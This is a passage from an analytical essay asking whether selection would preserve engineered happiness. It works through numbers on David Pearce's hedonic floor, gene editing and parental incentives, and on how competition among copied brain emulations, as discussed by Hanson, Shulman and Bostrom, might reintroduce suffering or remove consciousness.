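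Gradients of bliss can avoid both problems if the pleasure depends on the right things, such as health, friendship and the welfare of one's children. Pearce thinks they could be stable because fitness depends on how people behave and reproduce, not on a particular feeling. This makes stability possible, but it doesn't show that such a population would outcompete one that also used pain.

Gradients also may not last, because it is unclear why people who could set their own mood would stay at +85 when +100 was available. Pearce admits this and calls his forecast that gradients will last indefinitely a conjecture. He thinks our distant descendants might choose constant rapture and leave all practical work to machines. He expects selection to have stopped by then, because people will have become effectively immortal and filled every niche.

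If selection hadn't stopped, people who chose constant rapture would leave few descendants, and the population would gradually fill with people who couldn't or wouldn't change their own moods. That would preserve gradients, but it might weaken the floor, because some of those who refused might distrust all engineering of feeling and refuse a floor for their children too.

### New mutations

Mutation would break the floor in some people even if everybody wanted to keep it. Suppose that the floor depends on a gene that mutation disables in one birth in 100,000, and that nobody repairs it. The result depends on how many children the affected people have:

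- With as many children as everyone else, they would make up half of the population after about 69,000 generations, or 1.9 million years.
- With 1% fewer, their share would settle at 1 in 1,000, where new mutations replace the cases that selection removes. In a population of 10 billion, that is 10 million people.
- With 1% more, they would spread. A population of 10 billion would produce about 100,000 new cases in each generation, so some of their lines would almost certainly survive.

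So selection alone would not abolish suffering, even if it favoured the floor. Engineers could add a backup floor that worked independently of the first. If each failed in one birth in 100,000, both would fail in one birth in 10 billion. Doctors could also test embryos and repair the faulty ones.

Pearce's main reply, in HedWeb's *Objections, No 26*, is strongest here. He argues that selection will no longer be blind, because parents will choose genes for the effects they expect. Suppose again that people without the floor have 1% more children, but that doctors repair the floor in a fraction $m$ of those children. The odds of lacking the floor are then multiplied by $1.01(1-m)$ in each generation. This factor is below 1 if $m$ is at least 1%, so doctors would have to repair only about one case in 100. Even with an advantage of 10%, they would have to repair only about 9% of cases.

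But the repairs have to reach the families in which the variant is spreading. If half of these families always accept repair and the other half always refuse, the refusers keep their whole 1% advantage. If children inherit or learn the attitude that makes people refuse, selection then spreads it along with the missing floor. Foresight can stop a variant that parents don't want, but it is much less effective when carriers want to keep the variant.

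In a reply on HedWeb, Pearce also makes a weaker argument. He says that the feel of suffering is not adaptive in itself, so we can predict that the genes behind it will disappear. But selection does not tend to remove a feeling that does not affect fitness, so the prediction must depend on what parents will want. Pearce grants in the same reply that a society that chooses its children's genes may be based on something other than engineered happiness.

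### Children of unedited parents

Many people would probably still have children in the ordinary way, for religious reasons, on principle or by accident. HedWeb's *Objections, No 31* concedes that some suffering will persist as long as they do. They would also have children with people who had the floor, and the effect would depend on how the floor works.

Suppose that engineers have edited 90% of the copies of each relevant gene in the population, and that people choose their partners without regard to the edits. Everyone has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. If the genes pass to children independently of each other, the share of children with a working floor is:

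| What the floor requires | Children who have it |
|---|---|
| One edited copy of one gene | 99% |
| Two edited copies of one gene | 81% |
| Two edited copies of each of ten genes | 12% |

A complicated floor could therefore disappear within a few generations, much faster than mutation could destroy it. Engineers would do better to put the whole design in one place on a chromosome and build it so that a single copy is enough.

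Some variants that weaken the floor might also persist because having one copy is useful. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. BLTC's talk mentions that psychological traits might work in a similar way, though nobody has proved it. Suppose people with one copy of a variant have the most children, people with none have 1% fewer, and people with two have 4% fewer. The variant would settle at 20% of all copies of the gene, and 4% of people would have two copies. If two copies disabled the floor, selection would keep 4% of people without it, even if suffering itself gave no advantage.

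Unedited people might also have larger families. If they started at 10% of the population and had 20% more children than everyone else, they would be half of it after 12 generations, or about 340 years. This is far quicker than the 19,000 years in the earlier example, and it could happen even if pain weren't useful. For example, a religion could encourage large families and forbid gene editing. The genes for suffering would then spread along with the religion.

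The growth would stop if about 17% of each generation left the group and had edited children. Nobody knows whether that many would leave. But customs usually change much faster than genes, and few groups are likely to keep the same birth rate and rules for 340 years.

Pearce replies that ordinary reproduction will have to end once medicine has cured ageing. If hardly anyone dies, the earth will fill up, and society will have to control births strictly. Children will then be rare and carefully planned, and he doubts that people will choose to create one who can suffer. On HedWeb, he says he deliberately avoids the question of how society would regulate births, and that a world in which every birth was planned might still keep the emotions of hunter-gatherers.

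Longer lives would slow selection. If a generation lasted 1,000 years, the 694 generations in the example above would take 694,000 years. But strict limits on births would greatly increase the advantage of breaking them. In BLTC's talk, Pearce concedes that a tendency to cheat and have children might be highly adaptive, at least in the short run, if most people had none. Suppose one person in a million cheats, their descendants do the same, and the cheats double in number every 30 years while the rest of the population stays constant. After 20 doublings, or 600 years, there would be about as many cheats as other people.

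In this case the desire for children spreads, and that desire could be entirely pleasant. The cheats would bring suffering back only if they also lacked the floor. They might well lack it, since people hiding a pregnancy would probably avoid the clinics that edited embryos. Pearce suggests using biotechnology to weaken everyone's desire for children, but anyone it didn't work on would have the same advantage as the cheats. His reply therefore depends on effective enforcement.

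### Parents with ambitions

Parents who do use the clinics may want success for their children more than happiness. Pearce answers this objection in HedWeb's *Objections, No 30*, arguing that even pushy parents will avoid genes for depression because depressed and anxious children compete badly. He adds that happy children are more rewarding to raise. In BLTC's talk, he reports a few informal polls in which he asked people how happy a temperament they would give a future child, on a ten-point scale. Most chose 8 or 9, and a surprising number chose 10.

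He acknowledges that these polls were unscientific, and they asked about the hedonic set-point, not about a limit on how bad a person can feel. An ambitious parent might choose a cheerful temperament for a child and still think it useful for the child to feel terror before an exam or despair after failing it.

Pearce's own exceptions show how this could happen. He argues that low mood is no use to potential winners, but by this he means depression without periods of elation, which he expressly distinguishes from bipolar disorder, where depression alternates with mania. He notes elsewhere that many creative high achievers have had at least mild forms of bipolar disorder, which can also cause terrible suffering. A parent who wanted their child to become a famous artist might accept that risk for the child.

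Parents could also select for suffering unintentionally. In an example Pearce gives, mice with an extra copy of the NR2B gene had better memories than other mice but were also more sensitive to pain. He warns that parents who rushed to give their children several copies might end up with "pain-ridden child prodigies". If the genes that improved learning often increased pain, selection for intelligence would steadily favor more pain too, and engineers would have to find ways to separate the two effects.

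Competition can even lead parents to give up a floor that all of them would prefer to keep. Suppose that two children compete for a place worth 10 points to their parents. If both have the floor, or neither does, each has a 50% chance. If only one lacks it, fear of failure makes that child work harder and gives it an 80% chance. The parents count the fear as a loss of 2 points. One family's expected result is then:

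| | Rival has the floor | Rival lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Own child has the floor | 5 | 2 |
| Own child lacks it | 6 | 3 |

Whatever the other family does, each family does better by removing the floor. When both remove it, each gets 3 instead of 5, and neither child is any more likely to get the place. BLTC's talk describes this problem for height, since nobody gains if everybody's children are taller. Pearce argues that well-being is different because everyone can benefit from it at once. That is true, but in this example the parents are competing over drive, and they give up their children's well-being to do so.

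The result changes if the parents count the fear as a loss of more than 3 points, because keeping the floor is then their better choice whatever the other family does. It also changes if fear doesn't help. People with very low mood often perform worse, and a child who worked hard because success felt wonderful might do as well as a frightened one. The arms race begins only if suffering gives an advantage that no pleasant motive can match, and if parents care enough about that advantage.

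Pearce's genetic evidence is less convincing. In the 2008 talk, he says that people who go through three or more bad events in five years have an 80% chance of depression if they have two short copies of 5-HTTLPR, a variable stretch of DNA that affects serotonin transport in the brain, and a 30% chance if they have the long version. If so, parents could greatly protect a child by choosing one variant. But much larger studies have since failed to confirm the effect, and geneticists now attribute inherited differences in depression risk to a very large number of variants with tiny effects. This doesn't undermine Pearce's general argument, since he says in the same talk that no single gene causes depression, but it makes the practical task much harder than his example suggests.

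It also limits what parents can do by choosing among embryos. By 2025, companies in the United States were selling couples genetic scores for their IVF embryos, including scores for psychiatric conditions. Such a score adds up the small effects of many variants. Suppose that a score explains 4% of the differences in people's average mood, and that a couple picks the best of five embryos. The expected gain, in standard deviations of mood, is

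$$1.16 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{2}} \approx 0.16.$$

Here 1.16 is how far the best of five random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, and the division by 2 accounts for siblings differing less in their genes than strangers do. If set-points have a standard deviation of 2 points on Pearce's scale from −10 to +10, the child gains about a third of a point. Screening can only choose among variants the parents already have, so it can't install a floor at +70, which would require somebody to invent the necessary genes and write them in.

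Even such a small effect could outweigh ordinary selection on mood. Suppose that people whose genetic score for good mood is one standard deviation higher have 2% fewer children. The average score would then fall by 0.02 standard deviations per generation. Picking the best of five embryos raises the score itself by about 0.82 standard deviations, so the two effects would cancel out if only one couple in 40 did it. Present birth rates are therefore a poor guide to a future in which many parents choose embryos for good mood. They would matter more if most parents never used screening, or if those who used it chose for height or intelligence instead.

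Parents may be slow to choose radical changes in mood. Pearce expects most of them to begin with modest improvements, and the standard of normal happiness to rise afterwards. *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement* (Sandberg and Fabiano, 2017) cites research finding that people were less willing to enhance traits they considered fundamental, such as kindness, empathy and self-control, than other abilities. If people think of mood in the same way, the floor might spread slowly, and many people would remain unedited.

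### A simulation of chosen characters

Sandberg and Fabiano simulated a society in which people could change how much they cared about themselves and others. Although they didn't study pain or mood, their simulation is a useful comparison for a society in which people choose how they feel.

Each of the 100 agents had weights for how much it valued its own benefit and other agents' benefit. An altruist cared only about the other's benefit, an individualist only about its own, and a prosocial agent about both equally. If an agent got 2 and its partner got 6, the individualist's satisfaction was 2, the altruist's 6 and the prosocial agent's 4. In each of 5,000 rounds, every agent played ten games with random partners and then moved its own weights towards those of agents that seemed more successful. Occasionally an agent's weights changed at random.

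When nothing happened to agents with low benefits, the population ended up in one of two states. In one, nearly everybody was prosocial. In the other, agents wanted bad results for both themselves and their partners, and were highly satisfied because they got them. Sandberg and Fabiano then removed the agents with the lowest benefits in each round and replaced them with new ones. Removing the bottom 5% almost always made the self-destructive state unstable, while the prosocial one survived. Removing about 1% produced a shifting mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents. Sandberg and Fabiano suspect that the realistic figure for a developed country is below 5%, and quite possibly below 1%.

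The self-destructive agents resemble wireheads. They had found a way to be satisfied that didn't help them survive, and it lasted only while survival was easy. A hedonic floor that worked less well than pain could also last only under easy conditions, if it was common just because of fashion and parental preference.

Sandberg and Fabiano also examined an agent that planned ahead and judged each possible new character by the values it already had. An individualist would gain more by becoming an altruist, because altruists get better cooperation. Once it was an altruist, it would do more good as an individualist, so it could switch back and forth forever. A prosocial agent had no reason to change. Likewise, somebody living above +70 who valued feeling good would have no reason to remove the floor. But somebody who valued victory above everything else might remove it, however good life felt,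 if they believed fear would help them win.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, the simulated society shifted between periods of cooperation and cheating. Uniform populations cooperated reliably, but outside cheaters could easily invade them because no subgroup resisted. This is a reason to vary how trusting the members of a blissful society are. Doing so doesn't require letting anyone suffer, since people who never suffer can still differ in how suspicious or stubborn they are.

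### States that want fighters

Sandberg and Fabiano warn that competition between groups, which their simulation left out, could reverse their results. They cite a model by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, based on estimates of group size and food sharing in the Stone Age, in which cooperation within groups could evolve only together with hostility towards outsiders. If that model is right, a population that was kind to everybody would be extremely vulnerable to one that was kind only to its own members.

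A government that feared such an enemy might breed or engineer fighters. These fighters wouldn't necessarily suffer. Commanders might prefer soldiers who felt less fear and recovered quickly from injuries, as long as they still took care of themselves. Hostility could be pleasant, as it sometimes is for people who enjoy a fight. A state that wanted harder-working citizens would face the same choice as the ambitious parents, but it could impose its decision on millions of children at once and wouldn't have to count their fear as a loss.

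In BLTC's talk, Pearce admits that governments might again misuse eugenics for the supposed benefit of a class, race or nation. He thinks this unlikely because twentieth-century dictatorships depended on controlling information, which the internet makes harder. But that difficulty is little protection against a government that argues openly for tougher children and has the support of frightened voters.

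Pearce's better argument, in his reply on evolutionary stability, applies even if people remain selfish. If happy people are easy to exploit, each of them has a reason to make sure everyone else is happy and friendly too. They would therefore want any new people to have the same benevolent temperament, and want doctors to correct the genes of potential psychopaths before birth. Pearce doesn't claim to have proved that this would work, and calls his discussion "scenario-spinning, not true game-theoretic modelling".

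The argument is plausible within a single society, where people at risk can influence how others have children. Rival states have different incentives. Each would like the other's citizens to be gentle, but it can edit only its own, and it would have a reason to keep fear or pain if they really made its people harder to defeat. Both states might prefer that neither kept them, but each would need some way to check that the other had given them up.

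## What would competition do to copied human minds?

Selection among humans is slow because children take decades to grow up. Copying an emulated brain would be as easy as copying a file, and the copy could start work at once with all of the original's skills. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson argued that selection could then change human values about as fast as the world changes. He later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016).

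### Why wages would fall

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have her skills but not her possessions, her spouse or her job. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, but she would refuse to create someone whose life wasn't worth living. So she agrees if the copy can earn enough for what she considers a minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

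When a lawyer's mind is copied, each copy competes with other lawyers, so their wages fall. Another copy is still worth making as long as the wage is above the minimum. Most lawyers may refuse to copy themselves, but this makes little difference if those who agree are too numerous to conspire to keep wages up.

Suppose a lawyer earns 100,000 a year and an emulation costs 1,000 a year to run. If wages fall with the square root of the number of lawyers, then once there are $N$ times as many lawyers, each earns $100{,}000/\sqrt{N}$. Copying stops when

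$$\frac{100{,}000}{\sqrt{N}} = 1{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad N = 10{,}000.$$

That is about 13 doublings, which would take just over a year if the number of lawyers doubled every month. If wages fell only with the fourth root of the number of lawyers, they would still fall to the same level, but after about 27 doublings.

Each lawyer earns 1% of the old wage, but there are 10,000 times as many of them, so together they earn 100 times as much. In the simplest economic model that produces this square-root relationship, the owners of capital also earn 100 times as much. A human who used to make 100,000 from work and 10,000 from shares would make 1,000 from work and 1,000,000 from shares. This is why Hanson thinks the change could leave almost everybody better off, provided people own shares or governments tax the copies and compensate the losers. The emulations would spend all their earnings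 on staying switched on.

All of this assumes that emulations arrive before AI systems that can do the same work. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about the book, Hanson said that AI researchers typically told him their field had come 5–10% of the way to human abilities in 20 years, which would put human-level AI two to four centuries away. AI has improved much faster since then, so emulations may never dominate the labour market. *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch's interview with Hanson, cites the book's own estimate that its forecast has less than a one in a thousand chance of being completely accurate. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that the book's reasoning isn't rigorous even granting that emulations are possible. But the wage argument doesn't depend on most of the book's details. It requires cheap copying, some people willing to copy themselves, and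 nobody able to stop them.

### The few people most emulations would come from

Hanson distinguishes two points at which copying could stop. At a values limit, hardly anyone who could do the work thinks copies are worth making at the current wage. At a subsistence limit, emulations can't support themselves on a lower wage, because reducing their standard of living would reduce their output by more than it saved.

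He expects competition to make values that limit copying less common. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 emulated lawyers won't make a copy that earns less than 5,000, while the remaining one will accept 1,000. The majority stops copying when there are 400 times as many lawyers as at the start. The minority keeps copying until there are 10,000 times as many, so its copies make up at least 96% of the total. The typical lawyer then accepts a life that almost all the original lawyers would have refused, even though no one has changed their mind.

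Investors would speed this up by looking for such people and lending to them first. If scanning a brain were expensive, or if the earliest emulations ran very fast and gained a lot of experience, Hanson thinks billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost all jobs. The people copied would be capable, would work for low wages, and would value life even when it was hard.

Selection for willingness to work would equally favour someone so cheerful that hardship barely bothers her and someone who is often miserable but believes she has a duty to carry on. It therefore doesn't determine how the workforce feels.

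The need for consent might favour cheerful minds, since people who expected their copies to be miserable could refuse to make them. But this protection is weak. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter points out that some egoists wouldn't identify with their copies and might agree to copying without asking what would happen to the copies. Consent also offers no protection against theft. Hanson warns that if pirates stole one copy of an emulation, they might torture millions of copies into working as slaves, and that the torture would leave no physical evidence.

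Hanson's account of what makes people accept hardship gives more reason to worry. In a 2010 post reprinted in his collection *Our Past*, he suggests that emulations might adapt best through the stoicism, self-sacrifice and self-control that he thinks turned foragers into farmers. Religious emulations, for example, might more readily accept being deleted and replaced by a more efficient version. Low incomes might also make it easier to enforce rules through fear. In another post in the collection, he says that farmers' greater self-control makes them more stressed and suicidal. If both posts are right, competition might favour people who are willing to work but unhappy. But the comparison is loose because farmers' stress may have come from things emulations would not face, such as famine and disease.

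### Low pay and long hours

An emulation earning only enough to survive wouldn't need to buy food, heating or medicine. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, evidently Hanson, argues that even if emulations had to work many hours to survive, they might feel no pain, hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted to. Bostrom adds that virtual surroundings could be cheap, so emulations might work in a mountaintop palace or on a beach.

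Another commenter objected that emulations that cared about such luxuries would lose out to ones that focused entirely on work. Hanson answered that the surroundings only have to avoid being too distracting. That seems right if the luxuries use almost no computing power. But if the palace used 1% of an emulation's computing power, it would last only if it raised output by about 1%.

Caplan made a different case for optimism on Econlib (2009). He argued that even if the average person could afford only two children, entertainment and virtual reality might be so cheap that anyone who chose not to have a child could buy an enormous amount of fun with the money saved. His argument is more plausible for humans, whose children are expensive, than for emulations. A copy of the lawyer pays for its own hardware, so the original saves little by not making one.

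Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that, in surveys, people who live in poverty don't share the romantic view some others have of it. The economists Sacks and Stevenson found that life satisfaction is higher on average in richer countries and typically rises as a country's economy grows. But poor people are often hungry or ill, and emulations need not be either, so these findings are weak evidence of how emulations would feel.

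Hanson also points out that most humans who have ever lived were poor, and denies that a low wage makes someone's life like a slave's. He asks people horrified by emulations to look at that world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it, since it might contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living.

Even if he is right about this, the abolitionist project could still have failed. Suppose an emulation spends 80% of its time at +3 and 20% at −4, on Pearce's scale for present-day humans. Its average is +1.6, and it may well be glad to exist, but it still suffers for a fifth of its life. Multiplying the number of such workers by 10,000 would multiply this suffering by 10,000 too.

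Hanson doesn't expect emulations to become as poor and overworked as possible, because selection would favour whatever earned their lineage the most money in the long run, and some leisure might increase those earnings. For example, an hour off in a 16-hour waking day removes a sixteenth of the working time. It would survive competition if it made the other 15 hours at least 6.7% more productive. Some tired workers would therefore get rest, but only as much as increased their output.

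### Copies that last an hour

Emulations could also avoid tiredness without resting. In humans, fatigue, distraction and boredom reduce output, and sleep stops it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulation regularly and finding the saved state in which it worked best. For each short task, the operator would run a copy from that state and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

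Suppose a worker produces 15 units in her best hour but averages 5 an hour over a whole day and night. A series of copies, each starting from the beginning of that best hour and running for one hour, would produce three times as much on the same hardware. This would take 24 copies a day, or 8,760 a year.

These copies would never be exhausted, and they might never be bored, but they could still suffer, because people don't always work best when they feel good. Suppose the lawyer's most productive hour came just before a deadline, when she was terrified of losing her job. She may feel that way for only one hour in 1,000, but if copies of her from that hour did all the work, terror would be the workforce's normal state, even though nobody had altered her mind.

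Suffering also reduces output less when lives are short. Suppose the lawyer produces 10 units in a calm hour and 12 in a frightened one, but the fright ruins her sleep and reduces the next day's output by 5. If she has to work the next day, fear leaves her with 7 units instead of 10, so an employer who wants the most work keeps her calm. If the operator deletes her copy after an hour, there is no next day's output to lose, and the employer prefers the 12 units produced in fear. Early deletion would also prevent the despair and breakdown that normally count against designs that include pain.

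The same reasoning applies to pleasant moods. An hour of manic enthusiasm might normally cause days of depression, but a copy deleted at the end of the hour would not experience them. If the enthusiastic copy produced 13 units, it would replace the frightened one. Deleting copies after a task therefore reduces the drawbacks of extreme moods in general, and whether the usual extreme would be pleasant or unpleasant depends on which is more productive.

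Physical pain would be less useful to emulations. An emulation working at a virtual desk has no skin to burn, a copy that lasts an hour can't wear out a joint, and the saved original it was copied from doesn't deteriorate. If competition favoured suffering among such emulations, it would more likely favour fear or anxiety than the pain of injuries.

### Willingness to be deleted

Deleting copies after a task is efficient only if they don't resist. A copy that wants to live might spend its time looking for an escape instead of working. Shulman argues that selection could therefore favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

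A superorganism would have other advantages besides copies that always work at their best. It could teach thousands of copies by different methods, make the most successful one the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could limit the number of copies of an improved worker to keep wages high enough to recover the cost of the research. It would also be more willing to take risks in war. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy by attacking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies on hardware built with the spoils.

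When wages only just cover the cost of hardware, a small productivity advantage is decisive. If each member of a superorganism produces output worth 1,020 and each ordinary emulation produces 1,000, the superorganism can bid the price of hardware up to 1,020, which the ordinary emulations can't afford.

Some people may already have attitudes that would let them accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who thinks a person survives in their copies may regard the deletion of one copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk, as Hanson says some would. Others might think that a deleted copy dies but accept death for a cause, as some soldiers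 do.

Emulations could also make their descendants more accepting. If an emulation, A, creates B and C and cares about both equally, A gets more of what she wants when B and C care equally about each other. So even an emulation who cares only about her own descendants has a reason to make them loyal to the whole family.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied to Shulman that ordinary contracts could provide most of a superorganism's advantages. A future copy could agree, before it was created, that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for it. There would be some selection for emulations that accepted such deals peacefully, but much less than a fully loyal superorganism would need. Loyalty also has disadvantages. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and that learning may be hard to combine in one mind. If the operator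 always returns to a single template, the worker who is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist.

This is a good objection to the idea that one superorganism would take over the world. It matters less to the question of what copied minds would feel, because Hanson and Shulman both expect selection to favour minds that accept deletion to some degree.

Accepting deletion can remove some suffering. A copy that thinks of deletion as forgetting an evening probably doesn't dread it. If dread is distracting, copies that feel none will also get more done, and selection should reduce it further. But the soldier in Shulman's comparison could be terrified and go into battle anyway, and if she fights just as well, selection wouldn't favor calm. Neither attitude changes how the task itself feels, so a copy that accepts deletion could still be miserable while it works.

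Selection for emulations that accept suffering could even make suffering more common, because it removes the reluctance that protects them. Suppose an emulation can do a task in a pleasant state, producing output worth 1,000, or in an awful state, producing output worth 1,050. If it demands 100 extra to work in the awful state, the employer will choose the pleasant one. But if it accepts the same pay for both, the employer gains 50 by choosing the awful one.

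Bostrom suggests that emulations might need an escape hatch that would let them choose oblivion if life became permanently worse than not existing. The hatch would help those who used it, but selection would work against using it, because emulations that kept working however bad they felt would leave more copies than equally unhappy ones that left. After enough copying, a low rate of leaving would be little evidence that emulations were happy. Copies that last an hour might not have time to use the hatch.

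### Would the most productive mood be pleasant?

None of this determines an emulation's mood, because owners could set it to whichever mood gets the most work done. Bostrom therefore warns against imagining how we would feel in an emulation's place.

Human happiness gives some grounds for hope. People worldwide rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and studies of how often people have recently had good and bad feelings find a net score of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If moderate happiness has usually been adaptive for human minds, it might be adaptive for emulations too. Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence, because what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help modified emulations in virtual offices.

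Hanson also suggests why humans might be happier than is efficient. Cheerfulness may have spread because it showed other people that someone was healthy, well regarded and expecting good fortune. It would then have helped our ancestors make friends, even if it didn't help them get things done. An employer who could measure an emulation's output directly would not need it to look cheerful. Emulations that deal with clients might still benefit from seeming happy, but Hanson notes that they may have more conscious control over their faces than humans do. If so, they could fake smiles, and other people would have less reason to take those smiles seriously.

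Bostrom suggests that anxious workers might outperform joyful ones if joy led to flights of fancy that most employers don't want. But anxious people also waste effort worrying. The studies of human anxiety and fatigue discussed earlier don't settle the question, because their participants couldn't choose a mood for each task.

Different jobs might well favour different moods. Anxiety may help someone who checks contracts for mistakes and hinder someone who has to think of a new legal argument. If anxiety gave a 2% advantage in a tenth of jobs, and hardware took up all of an emulation's wages, cheerful workers in those jobs would be unable to pay for their hardware, and a tenth of the workforce would be anxious. In the other nine-tenths of jobs, a 2% advantage for cheerful workers would be enough to drive out anxiety. Suffering could therefore return even if happiness were better for most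 work.

How bad this would be depends on how much anxiety is useful. A checker who feels −1 while looking for errors suffers much less than Bostrom's worker on the endless treadmill. Strong fear often interferes with careful work, so the most productive level of anxiety for such a job may be low. The treadmill is more worrying as an example of painful effort than of anxiety. Bostrom notes that we seldom make a full effort and that doing so is sometimes painful. If working at their limit is inherently painful for human minds, owners who wanted the most output would keep causing that pain until somebody found a way to edit it out.

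### Choosing minds and editing them

Owners could get a more productive mood either by choosing among the people available for scanning or by editing the minds they already had.

Copying only the most productive people would probably change average mood only modestly. Suppose investors copy the 30 most productive of 10 million people. If productivity follows a normal distribution, these 30 average about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. If productivity and mood have a linear relationship with correlation $r$, the average mood of the 30 should differ from the population's by $4.7r$ standard deviations. With a correlation of −0.1, their mood would be about half a standard deviation lower, or roughly 1 point on Pearce's scale if a standard deviation is again 2 points. With a correlation of −0.5, it would be almost 5 points lower. So choosing the most productive people would create a miserable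 workforce only if misery and productivity were strongly linked, or if the investors were unlucky. Luck matters more when investors copy fewer people. If half of all emulations were copies of one woman with chronic depression, that half might be depressed even if her depression did not make her more productive.

Editing the software could produce much larger changes. Shulman expects most experiments to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, but operators could delete the failures and copy the rare successes. Hanson mentions cruder methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, which could be tried repeatedly on copies that start from the same state. He doesn't recommend them, but he thinks someone would use them if they worked. He also suspects they would be unnecessary, because human values already vary enough to supply the workers employers want.

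The search for better minds could cause a great deal of suffering even if it ended in happy ones. Suppose a company tries a million alterations to find one that makes its workers both happier and more productive, and a tenth of the failures spend an hour in severe distress. That is about 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. Competition would encourage companies to keep searching, because at subsistence a company that fell behind might not survive. Shulman adds that the same pressure could make companies adopt changes that raised output but also the risk of insanity.

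Choosing which people to copy can't by itself bring suffering back after the abolitionist project has succeeded. If everyone whom investors could scan had a working hedonic floor, even the gloomiest would never feel worse than neutral, and investors who preferred gloomy workers would only get people who were less happy than the rest. For suffering to return, someone would have to edit it in or find a person without the floor. That person might be the child of unedited parents, or might survive only as a brain scan made before the floor was invented. One scan of such a person could be enough, because it can be copied to make billions of workers.

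The unedited person would then have to outperform the best emulations with a floor, including those that engineers had edited to be more productive. An anxious lawyer from the twenty-first century might easily beat a contented one whose only edit was the floor. The anxious lawyer would have a harder time against one whose engineers had tried a million ways to make small drops in pleasure hold that lawyer's attention. But engineers could also edit the anxious lawyer, so the worry depends on whether pain still has an advantage after they have improved both kinds of mind.

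## Could competition remove enjoyment or consciousness instead of adding suffering?

Engineers who could add pain to a mind or remove it could also remove all feeling, and a competitor that felt nothing might get more done than a happy mind or a suffering one. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described how competition could produce a world of minds that feel nothing, or one of conscious workers with nothing to enjoy. He wanted to undermine what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing better things because it has so far, and he wasn't predicting either outcome.

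He argues that people can't tell from a long record of progress how lucky they have been. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, before anyone can wonder about its origins. Everyone who does wonder lives on one of the other 0.1% and looks back on a long record of progress. They would see the same record if progress were almost certain. And even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the conditions that favoured minds like ours may not last.

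### Minds rented in parts

Bostrom's first scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", begins with emulations that copy themselves. As neuroscience improves, engineers learn to isolate modules of a mind, such as those for arithmetic or language, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard are compatible with more of the others and are more profitable, so standards spread. An emulation can then rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts and a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally let an executive module examine her goals and manage her life. Bostrom compares emulations that keep doing these tasks themselves to people who knit their own cardigans.

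Suppose an emulated person costs 1,000 a year to run, and her simulated brain consists of ten equally expensive modules, each of which she needs a tenth of the time. To keep her own brain, she has to run all ten continuously, but she could instead rent modules by the hour. If a tenth of a year's use of each module costs 15, renting all ten costs 150. Once competition has pushed wages down to 150, nobody can afford the 1,000 a year to keep a whole mind running.

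This could happen without anyone choosing to become unconscious. Using a calculator doesn't take away anyone's feelings, and perhaps renting a better memory doesn't either, but after enough of these purchases there may be no mind left for the modules to serve. Bostrom compares such systems to corporations, which can be complex and capable without, most people assume, having any feelings beyond those of their staff. With no staff, these systems might have no feelings at all, and he calls the result an uninhabited society, however rich and clever it might be.

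The modules might not fit together well enough for this to work. In the example, each rented module saves the emulation 85 a year, so she is better off keeping her own if translating between the rented module and the others costs more than that. Bostrom accepts that the most efficient combination of abilities could be about the size of a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to expect this, because minds like ours may be best only for brains made of nerve cells.

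We also don't know whether outsourcing would remove feeling. A functionalist might suspect that a module that performed the function of fear or pain would feel something like it. Bostrom argues that we can imagine a society of this kind with no feeling in it, but this doesn't show that competition would produce one.

### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but they no longer do the things people value for their own sake, such as joking, dancing, playing games, making love and raising children. Enjoying these activities helped our ancestors leave descendants, but in future the fittest agents might do nothing but repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

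Bostrom doesn't predict suffering in either scenario. In the first, nobody is left to feel anything. In the second, he says only that the world would have lost most of what gives life value. The word "drudgery" describes the workers' activity without specifying how it feels to them.

### Why people don't already live like this

Bostrom says humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium because our desires evolved under different conditions and there hasn't been enough time for selection to adjust them. People who wanted as many children as possible would donate sperm or eggs as often as they could, but hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries usually have far fewer children than they could support.

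He thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control. Cultural change might raise birth rates sooner. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control. A 1953 study found that Hutterite women had nine children each on average. At that rate, if nobody left or died young, 10,000 people would become ten billion in just over nine generations, or about 260 years. A population of emulations could double within days, so selection could change their desires much sooner.

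Bostrom therefore considers our present comfort poor evidence about the future. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and that was possible only because people reproduce slowly and don't especially want to reproduce faster. A population that kept doubling would eventually run out of room even if it expanded into space at the speed of light, because the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time.

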